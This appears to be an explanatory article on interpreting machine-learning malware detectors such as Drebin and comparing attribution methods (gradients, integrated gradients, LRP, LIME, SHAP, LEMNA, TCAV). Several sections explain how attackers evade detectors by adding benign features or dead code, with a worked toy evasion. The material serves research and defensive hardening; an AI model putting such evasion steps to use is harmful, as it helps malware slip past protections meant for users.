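# Interpreting machine-learning security classifiers: does it make them harder to evade?

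## Security classifiers, evasion and the proposal to interpret them

A security classifier, or detector, is a trained model that labels a file, message, network connection or piece of code as malicious or harmless. Spam filters and malware scanners are familiar kinds. The model uses patterns that a learning algorithm extracted from a large set of labelled examples, rather than rules that an expert wrote.

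When a detector blocks spam or malicious software (malware), attackers evade it by changing the message or program until the detector lets it through, while making sure it still does its harm. A detector is more robust the less its detection rate falls when attackers try to evade it. Hardening a detector means changing its model, features or training to make evasion more difficult.

Many detectors are too complicated for anyone to interpret. McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, the report of a US-German research workshop, called this opacity a major obstacle to using machine learning in security. Researchers have proposed using explanation methods to find out what a detector relies on, so that its designers can repair weak spots before attackers exploit them. This proposal combines several claims that can be true or false independently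 of one another.

### Drebin, a detector that adds up weights

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presents a detector for Android malware that uses static analysis, which means that it reads an app without running it. The detector is simple enough to describe in full, and later researchers have repeatedly attacked and hardened it.

Drebin collects information from an Android app's manifest and its compiled code. The manifest is a file in which every app declares what it needs. From it, Drebin collects the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system events it listens for, such as the phone finishing its start-up. From the code, Drebin collects calls to functions that Android guards with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often appear in malware (reading the device's identity number, sending text messages,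 running external commands) and every network address. Each item is a string of text, and each distinct string is a feature, one measured property of the input. The apps in the study yielded roughly 545,000 features.

An app thus becomes a vector with 545,000 positions, holding a 1 for each feature the app contains and a 0 everywhere else. For training, Arp and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary separating malicious from harmless examples with the widest possible margin. The result is one weight *w* per feature. To score an app *x*, Drebin adds up the weights of the features that are present:

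f(x) = Σ w_s, summed over every feature s in x

If the sum exceeds a threshold *t*, Drebin flags the app as malware. A feature with a positive weight counts towards that verdict, and one with a negative weight counts against it.

Arp and colleagues evaluated Drebin on 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, collected between August 2010 and October 2012. They counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. They trained Drebin on two thirds of the data, tested it on the rest and repeated this ten times with different random splits. Drebin caught 94% of the malware and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless apps. Nine of the ten scanners caught less, though they also raised fewer false alarms.

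The random split puts members of the same malware families into both the training and the test data, so the 94% figure describes malware that resembles what the model has already seen. When Arp and colleagues kept a whole family out of training, Drebin had difficulty detecting it, and putting just ten samples back raised average detection by more than 25 percent. The figure also does not measure detection of malware that someone has altered to evade Drebin. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues later complained more broadly that evaluations of such detectors report the share of right and wrong answers but neglect why anyone should consider the learned model reliable.

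Drebin was also an early attempt to answer that question, since it explains its verdicts. Because the score is a plain sum, the software can list the features with the largest weights and insert them into template sentences ("App uses hardware feature camera"). An explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in one decision is called an attribution, and for a linear model like this one it is exact. The FakeInstaller malware family hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to expensive numbers that its creators own. Its largest average contributions came from features an analyst would find sensible: a call that sends text messages (1.12), the permission to send them (0.84) and the telephone hardware (0.57).

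### How attackers evade such a model

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to evade the classifier, because adding features to an app adds their weights to its score. The five largest contributions for FakeInstaller sum to 3.55. Suppose an attacker knows of eight features typical of harmless apps, each with a weight of −0.5 (an invented figure). Adding them contributes −4, which more than cancels those five, and the app still sends its messages. Arp and colleagues conceded in 2014 that an attacker may lower the score by building benign features into malware. They hoped that careful cleaning of the training data and frequent retraining would limit the damage.

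*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) traces academic work on evasion back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of ordinary mail. Around 2005 they began to put their text inside images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with text recognition, and spammers then added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli advise designers to simulate attacks before deployment instead of waiting for new ones to appear, and to include the worst case, an attacker who knows everything about the system. Any claim of robustness needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows the defence and targets it.

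Adding features is usually easier for an attacker than removing them. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Removing a feature can easily break the malicious function, because the malware may need that feature. Requesting one more permission doesn't change how the existing code behaves. Code features are nearly as easy to add, because an attacker can insert instructions that the app never executes. An obvious countermeasure is to discard features that come from such code. The attacker must then alter code that does run, without breaking the app or causing unwanted behaviour.

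The asymmetry is a tendency that depends on the file format and the tools. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) used EvadeML to study detectors of malicious PDF files. EvadeML is an automated attack that deletes and swaps parts of a file as well as inserting them. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file is still malicious.

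### Changing the numbers and changing the file

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes attacks that only change an app's features from attacks that produce a working app. If *z* is the app and φ(z) = x is its feature vector, a feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the model labels x + δ harmless, with limits on which features may change. A problem-space attack looks for a sequence of edits *T* to the app itself such that the model labels φ(T(z)) harmless.

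The second attacker must satisfy four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically. The edited app must behave as before, which in practice means passing a set of tests. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the edits must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of dead code before the app reaches the model.

Real edits also cause other changes. A new function call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, and those may be features too. So an attacker who aims for x + δ ends up at x + δ + η, where η is what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These can raise or lower the malice score, and for software the attacker generally cannot predict which.

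Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits. The converse does not hold in general, but it does if the attacker can turn every permitted change to the feature values into a valid edit of the file, which is roughly true of the pixels in an image and far from true of software. A detector is therefore safe if no feature-space attack exists and the limits allow for everything an attacker can do to a file. If a feature-space attack does exist, it shows only that a working attack may be possible.

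A second problem with feature-space studies is that they usually measure the burden on an attacker by how much the feature values change. Tong and colleagues point out that this has little to do with harm. An attacker can change the values a lot by inserting many instructions that do nothing, and the malware stays intact. Deleting a single JavaScript tag changes them very little but may disable the malware.

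### What people mean by interpretability

"Interpretability" has no agreed technical meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) surveys why researchers want it and what they call interpretable. Lipton lists five motives: trust in the model, clues about causes, transfer to situations unlike the training data, useful information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. He sees the same mismatch behind all five, which is that training rewards accuracy on data like the data already collected, while the people who deploy the model care about something this accuracy doesn't measure.

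Lipton discusses security under the heading of transfer. His first example is a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have become dangerous if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat. He writes that security is worse because the environment might be "actively adversarial". He gives the examples of images that fool a neural network after changes no person would notice, and of credit scores. The scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, a linear method, and named interpretability as a reason. Applicants can still improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, and FICO acknowledges that people can manipulate their ratings.

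That example gives reason to doubt that readability brings robustness, because the company chose the model for its readability and the people it assesses game it successfully. Lipton treats adversarial settings as a reason people ask for interpretability, but he does not argue that interpreting a model makes it more resistant to attack.

He divides the ways of making a model interpretable into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model itself works, and he divides it into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Linear models have it, for example, because one can prove that training converges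 to a unique solution.

Drebin does well on the last of these and unevenly on the other two. Nobody can hold 545,000 weights in mind, but a single verdict involves only the features present in one app, so a patient person could check the addition. Lipton recognizes this distinction between the size of a model and the computation needed for one prediction. The features are readable strings, which helps with decomposability, but their weights can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

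A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. It may be a sentence, a picture, a list of similar cases, an attribution or a surrogate model, which is a simple model trained to imitate the complex one so that people can read it. Post-hoc explanations let the designer keep the accurate model, but they may be plausible and wrong. Lipton compares them with university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden discrimination. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and how convincing it sounds is no evidence of that.

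### When explanation is needed, and how to test it

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that many systems need no explanation. Postal-code sorting, for example, works, has been studied thoroughly, and makes only occasional errors, which are tolerable. They argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, which can be quantified, for example by putting error bars on the estimated position of a missile. Error bars can't account for a consideration that was left out of the problem statement.

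Two of their scenarios fit malware detection closely. The first is safety, where the designers cannot list every situation in which the system may fail. The second is a mismatched objective, where the algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Drebin is trained to match antivirus labels on apps from 2010 to 2012, but its users want it to catch future malware, including malware written in response to it.

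Doshi-Velez and Kim then set out three levels at which to evaluate an explanation method. Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, has experts perform the real task and measures whether the explanations improve the result. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay participants, who might predict a model's output from an explanation. One suggested exercise asks people what they would have to change in an input to get a different output, which is also what an attacker needs to know to evade a security classifier. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants and instead scores a formal proxy, such as how few features an explanation mentions. It is easy to run, but it is only as good as the earlier evidence that the proxy reflects the quality of an explanation.

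Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Testing the claim that explanations lead to detectors that are harder to evade takes a lot of work. Designers would have to repair a detector with explanations, a comparison group would have to repair it without them, and capable attackers would have to try to evade both repaired detectors. Researchers mostly test something smaller. *SoK* (2022), a survey by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, looked at over 300 papers and classified 75 of them. It found that 58% of the work aimed to support a model's users, only 22.3% supported its designers, and just 14% included studies with actual users. Intuition is not a safe substitute for such tests. Researchers had already found technical shortcomings in several established interpretability methods by 2020, when *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* warned that unverified intuition about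 these methods invites misunderstanding.

### The proposal as a chain of four claims

Several surveys make nearly the same case for interpreting detectors. Nadeem and colleagues call it model verification, in which designers use explanations to check that a model works as intended and to find features it should not be using. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write that developers who know how a model works can identify its vulnerabilities and fix them in advance, but that attackers can use the same knowledge to find the weak points. In Drebin, for example, the weights that justify a verdict to an analyst are the ones an evader would want to see.

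The proposal works only if the explanation is faithful and reveals a weakness, someone can repair that weakness, and the repaired detector resists an adaptive attack. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the next.

When a model is not a simple sum, explanations of its decisions may not be faithful. McDaniel and colleagues list among the field's open problems how to tell whether a generated explanation is the real reason for a decision.

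Even a faithful explanation may fail to reveal a weakness, because it describes only the model, while a weakness also depends on what attackers can do. Tong and colleagues found that standard statistical methods could not identify the features that a malicious PDF must keep to function. An attribution has the same limitation, because it measures how much a feature moves the score, not how hard it would be for an attacker to change that feature.

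Understanding why a classifier fails may not be enough to repair it, because the samples it misses may contain too few useful features. In the Drebin study, the detector reliably detected all but one of the 20 largest malware families. The exception was Gappusin, whose members mainly download other malware. Arp and colleagues could often extract features that matched the known description of Gappusin, including the name of its server. They understood that the detector missed these apps because they had too few malicious features to push the score over the threshold.

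Pierazzi and colleagues produced working malicious apps that evaded both Drebin and a hardened variant with more evenly spread weights, taking a few minutes per app. Tong and colleagues retrained PDF detectors against EvadeML and found that they withstood EvadeML but were fragile against other attacks, so surviving the attack that prompted a repair is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

### Three things an explanation may reveal

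If a faithful explanation shows that a detector relies heavily on some feature, the designer's response should depend on the kind of feature.

A feature may be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable link to malice. In a toy example from a later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs. A classifier trained on the set may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it will score well on held-out pictures from the same set. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a real example from PDF malware, where an earlier attack had shown that the presence of font objects was a critical feature for a detector, although fonts do not make a file dangerous.

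The feature may instead be a true sign of malice that is easy to fake or hide, or it may be a conserved feature, which an attacker cannot remove without breaking the malicious function. Drebin's published weights contain plausible examples of both. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how Android malware works, which Arp and colleagues did not test.

| Feature | Malware family | Average weight | What losing it would take |
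| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network address lebar.gicp.net | GoldDream | 0.93 | Moving to another server name |
| Listening for a change in battery state | DroidKungFu | 1.26 | Starting the malicious service on some other event |
| Call that sends a text message | FakeInstaller | 1.12 | Hiding the call from static analysis |
| Permission to send text messages | FakeInstaller | 0.84 | Giving up the paid messages, or getting around Android's permission system |

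The server name and the permission have almost the same weight, so the weights don't show that the server name is disposable while the permission is central to what the malware does. The two rows for FakeInstaller also show that whether a feature is conserved depends on how a detector measures it. The malware has to send messages, but encrypted code can hide the call from a tool that never runs the app. The permission remains visible in the manifest unless the malware first breaks into the phone's administrator account and no longer needs to request it.

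The remedy for a shortcut is to remove the feature or collect data in which it no longer predicts the label. Removing a genuine but easily hidden sign would discard useful information, since many attackers will not bother to hide it. It is better to limit how much the verdict can depend on that sign, or to measure something closer to the behaviour itself. If a feature is conserved, the designer wants the model to rely on it more. Tong and colleagues did a version of this when they retrained PDF detectors against simulated attacks that had to leave the conserved features unchanged, and robustness to real attacks improved significantly.

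Relying on conserved features can cause false positives, because harmless software often has these features too. Most of the harmless apps that Drebin flagged sent text messages and read sensitive data, and had few other features to offset this.

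## How the explanation methods work

Drebin's score is a sum of feature weights, so those weights explain each classification exactly. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so neither has a single weight for each feature. Most of the methods below compute attributions for such models. To do so, they have to compare the input with something else, and the choice of comparison determines which features are credited with the result.

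The differences appear even in a detector small enough to check by hand. Like Drebin, it records each feature as 1 or 0. Its five weights are invented.

| Feature | In this malicious app? | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call that sends text messages | Yes | 1.0 |
| Permission to send text messages | Yes | 0.8 |
| Internet permission | Yes | 0.2 |
| Game graphics library | No | −0.9 |
| Settings screen | No | −0.7 |

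The score is f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where the bias b is a constant, −0.5. The detector flags an app as malware if its score is zero or more. This app scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the detector flags it.

### Gradient and gradient times input

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if the value of feature i went up slightly:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear detector, this is the weight, so the five values are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.7 for every app. In a neural network, the values depend on the input, and one backward pass computes all of them.

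In a photograph every pixel has some value, but an Android app lacks nearly all the features a detector knows about. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, point out that on such data the gradient singles out many features that the app does not contain, which makes the explanation hard to interpret. They therefore multiply each gradient by the feature's own value:

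Gradient×Inputᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The absent features score 0, so the five scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Melis and colleagues also divide each score by the sum of the absolute values to get percentages (here 50, 40 and 10). They average these percentages over a malware family to describe what the detector has learned about that family.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although the feature is the only reason the output isn't 0. A malware detector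 can behave like this when a file has more signs of malice than are needed to reach the maximum output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the entire change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the software evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points on the line, which takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

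With an all-zero baseline, the five-feature detector gets the same attributions as before. They sum to 2.0, which is 1.5 − (−0.5). Melis and colleagues note in their 2020 study of Android detectors that the two methods always give the same results for linear models with this baseline.

The baseline could instead be an ordinary game that has the graphics library and the settings screen but none of the other three features, which scores −2.1. The attributions then become 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, and the missing graphics library becomes the second most important reason for the verdict. Both answers are valid because they compare the app with different baselines, an empty app and a harmless one. The straight line passes through inputs that no app could produce, such as one with half a permission.

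Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to receive a nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They also argued that the straight line from the baseline to the input is the only path that treats interchangeable features equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supplied new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

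### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score itself and hand it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance. Each unit k passes its relevance Rₖ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

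Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two features, it passes 0.4 to the first and 0.2 to the second. A unit that feeds several others adds up the relevance it gets from them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which Bach and colleagues compare to a conservation law.

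Bach and colleagues state that this law allows many solutions, and the five-feature detector shows how much they can differ. The formula above splits the score of 1.5 in the ratio 1.0 : 0.8 : 0.2, giving 0.75, 0.6 and 0.15. For linear models, they also describe a rule that shares the bias equally among all features, giving 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The graphics library's −0.1 comes from its share of the bias, not its weight. A common variant, ε-LRP, includes the bias in the denominator and adds a small number ε to prevent division by zero. If ε is negligible, it gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and leaves the −0.5 with the bias.

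Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain this last result in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that ε-LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, so agreement between the two methods on such a network is not evidence that either is right. They also found that ε-LRP stops producing meaningful attributions with some other functions, such as the sigmoid. They suspect this happens because ε-LRP divides a unit's output by its input, and this ratio can become extremely large when the input is near zero.

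Ancona and colleagues treat another method, DeepLIFT, in the same framework. It also works backward through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the score and a baseline's score. It usually approximates integrated gradients well and needs far fewer passes. It fails on recurrent networks that multiply signals together, which security researchers use for sequences such as program code.

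### LIME

All of these methods need to see inside the model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the model's outputs. It makes altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple model g to those scores, with copies close to the original counting for more:

minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

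In this expression, z is an altered copy of the original, and z′ is a list of 1s and 0s recording which parts it keeps. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear g and set a maximum number of features. Their program selects that many features, then computes their weights by least squares.

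LIME makes the copies by randomly deleting features from the input. The example app has three features to delete, so there are eight possible copies, with scores from −0.5 for the empty app to 1.5 for the full one. A linear fit with a constant term recovers the three features' weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. It assigns no weight to the graphics library or the settings screen, because no copy contains them.

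If the detector returns a verdict but no score, the result is coarser. Of the eight versions, the six that keep the text-message call or the permission count as malware. When every version has equal weight, the fit gives those two features 0.5 each and the internet permission zero, so the difference between 1.0 and 0.8 disappears.

A linear fit can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. This is a shortcut in the sense used above, and nobody could have detected it from the accuracy figure alone. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input,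 that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion is a simpler test that needs only the model's outputs. It sets one feature to zero and records how far the score falls. This works when the score is a sum of separate feature contributions, but it can mislead when features interact. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if an app has the text-message call or the permission, and the app has both. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each an attribution of 0. If the detector requires both, deleting either one lowers the output to 0, so each gets an attribution of 1, and the attributions add up to 2 for an output of 1.

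Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players, solve this by averaging. One adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score changes when each feature arrives. In both examples the two features get ½ each. The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and f(S) is the score given only the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

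Most models cannot compute a score when some features are missing. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) therefore define f(S) as the average score when the features in S keep their values and the others vary, and call the resulting Shapley values SHAP values. These values can depend on whether the other features vary independently or in a way that fits the known ones. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that are sums, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

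The number of combinations doubles with every feature, so exact computation is infeasible for a detector like Drebin. Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose approximation, fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does. LIME gives more weight to copies that keep most of the input, while Kernel SHAP gives large weights to both nearly complete and nearly empty copies. With five features, a copy that keeps one or four of them gets a Kernel SHAP weight of 0.2, and a copy that keeps two or three gets about 0.07.

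For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average in a background sample. Suppose 5% of background apps have the text-message call, 5% the permission to send messages, 80% the internet permission, 60% the graphics library and 50% the settings screen. The features' credits for the example app are then 0.95, 0.76, 0.04, 0.54 and 0.35, in that order. The graphics library and settings screen get positive credit because at least half of the background apps have them and the example app doesn't, which makes it look more suspicious than average.

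The background also matters for features that almost every app has. Melis and colleagues report a harmless app for which the second-largest attribution, −15.4%, went to LAUNCHER, a manifest entry that makes a component start when the user opens the app. It occurs in 96% of harmless apps and 94% of malicious ones. Gradient times input compares the app with an empty one, so it gives this entry its full weight. Under the linear SHAP formula, the attribution would be 4% of the weight if 96% of the background apps had the entry.

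Explanation methods can disagree even when their attributions add up to the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ stays smaller as both inputs increase proportionally from zero, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

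### LEMNA, a method for security data

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argue that LIME's two assumptions often fail in security. The boundary between malicious and harmless inputs may bend sharply close to the input, and features may depend on their neighbours, as the bytes of a machine instruction do. LEMNA therefore fits a weighted mixture of K linear models instead of one:

y = Σₖ πₖ(βₖ · x + εₖ), subject to Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for every k

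The πₖ are the mixing weights, the βₖ are each model's coefficients and the εₖ are random errors. The constraint, known as fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of adjacent features can differ, so that neighbouring bytes get similar importance.

Like LIME, LEMNA starts by deleting random parts of the input and recording the outputs. An algorithm then alternates between assigning each altered copy to one of the K linear models and refitting those models to their copies, until the assignments settle. LEMNA picks the linear model that best fits the area around the original input and ranks the features by its coefficients. The five-feature detector is linear, so with a loose constraint LEMNA should return the same result as LIME. Neither method can measure the effect of features absent from the input.

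Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two tasks. In one, recurrent networks marked where functions begin in the machine code of 2,200 programs, compiled at four optimisation levels. In the other, a network classified 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files using 135 features. They trained the networks on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. They compared LEMNA with LIME, both using 500 altered copies of the input, and with a baseline that picked features at random.

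LEMNA imitated the networks' outputs much more closely than LIME did. Its root mean square error was 0.026 on the PDF task, against 0.118 for LIME, and 0.010 to 0.020 on the function task, against 0.153 to 0.178. The LEMNA paper then tested the selected features by changing the inputs. Deleting the top five of 200 bytes left the function detector with its original answer in at most 25% of cases. Copying the top five features of a PDF into a file of the opposite class changed that file's label 75% of the time. When the top five features were kept and everything else was randomised, 85–90% of inputs still got the original label. On the PDF files, LIME did no better than random selection.

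LEMNA beat LIME on its designers' own tests, but those tests included no gradient-based method. The copying test is also close to an attack. If copying features from a harmless PDF into a malicious one changes the label, that is a successful evasion in feature space.

Guo and colleagues then repaired the classifiers. For each mistake, they replaced the five features that had misled the network with random values to make a few new training examples, and retrained. On 3,000 PDF test files, missed malware fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. This was an early case of explanations leading to a measurable repair, but it targeted ordinary mistakes, and these counts do not measure resistance to evasion.

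### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate decision tree is meant to describe the whole detector, whereas an attribution covers only one decision. To build the tree, the analyst runs the detector on a large set of apps and trains the tree to predict the detector's verdicts rather than the true labels. The share of new apps on which the tree and the detector agree measures how well the tree imitates the detector.

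A tree that copied the five-feature detector perfectly would predict malware for any app with both the text-message call and the permission, unless the app also had both the graphics library and the settings screen. Unlike the per-feature lists, this rule includes the absent features and how they combine. But the tree learns it only if the set of apps includes enough with all four features.

Real detectors are harder to imitate. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn that an explanation of a whole complex model is often either too complicated to interpret or too simple to represent the model, so they use LIME to explain single predictions.

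A surrogate that isn't readable can still be useful if it supplies a gradient that the original model lacks. A random forest has no usable gradient, so Melis and colleagues trained a smooth model, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, on the forest's predictions. They then computed gradient times input on this surrogate, which agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps on average. They leave open how the choice of surrogate affects the explanation. They also measured agreement on ordinary apps, and the two models may disagree on apps altered to evade the forest.

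### Testing a concept instead of a feature

Single bytes or pixels mean little to an analyst. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, propose testing whether a network uses an idea that a person can name, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), has four steps:

1. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random examples. These need not come from the training data, and some of the experiments used only 30 pictures.
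2. The analyst feeds both sets into the network, records the activity of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra picture x, the software computes how the zebra score h would change if the layer's activity moved slightly towards the concept: S(x) = ∇h(layer(x)) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

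Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random examples. They accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The five-feature detector has no hidden layer, but its input can serve as one. A vector for "sends text messages" would point equally along the call and the permission, giving S = (1.0 + 0.8)/√2 ≈ 1.27. A linear detector has the same gradient everywhere, so S is positive for every app and the TCAV score is 1. A vector for "looks like a game", pointing along the two absent features, gives S ≈ −1.13 and a TCAV score of 0. TCAV can therefore show that game-like content lowers the malice score, but only if the analyst thinks to test for it.

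### What each method needs

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) divide explanation methods into white-box methods, which use the network's parameters, and black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. They note that a malware detector's operator usually has access to the network, so using a black-box method would discard information for no benefit. Black-box methods are useful for auditing a detector that runs as a remote service.

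| Method | What the analyst needs | Credit to the three present features | Credit to the two absent features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Gradients | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.9, −0.7 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at many points and a baseline (here all zeros) | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| ε-LRP | All weights and the activity of every unit | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
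| LIME, LEMNA | Outputs for altered copies | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | Not tested |
| SHAP | Outputs for altered copies and a background sample | 0.95, 0.76, 0.04 | 0.54, 0.35 |
| Surrogate tree | Outputs for a large set of apps | Rules, not credits | Rules, not credits |
| TCAV | A layer's activity, gradients and examples of each concept | One score per concept | One score per concept |

### Explaining a verdict and escaping it

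Gradient times input reports the text-message call and the permission, which explain to an analyst why the detector flagged this app. An attacker needs to know which changes would get the app past the detector. Adding the graphics library lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.6, and adding the settings screen as well lowers it to −0.1. The detector then passes the app, which still sends its text messages. Deleting the call and the permission would also work, with a score of −0.3, but it would defeat the malware's purpose. The attacker therefore needs the two added features, which gradient times input leaves out of the explanation by setting them to zero to make it readable.

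Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that produce a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. If someone invests 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second contributes 100. But any additional money would grow more in the second.

SHAP does list the absent features, but its values understate the effect of adding them. Subtracting 0.54 and 0.35 from 1.5 leaves 0.61, which wrongly suggests that adding both features would not be enough to evade the classifier. SHAP measures each feature's effect relative to an average app, which already has some of each feature, while the attacker changes each feature from absent to present.

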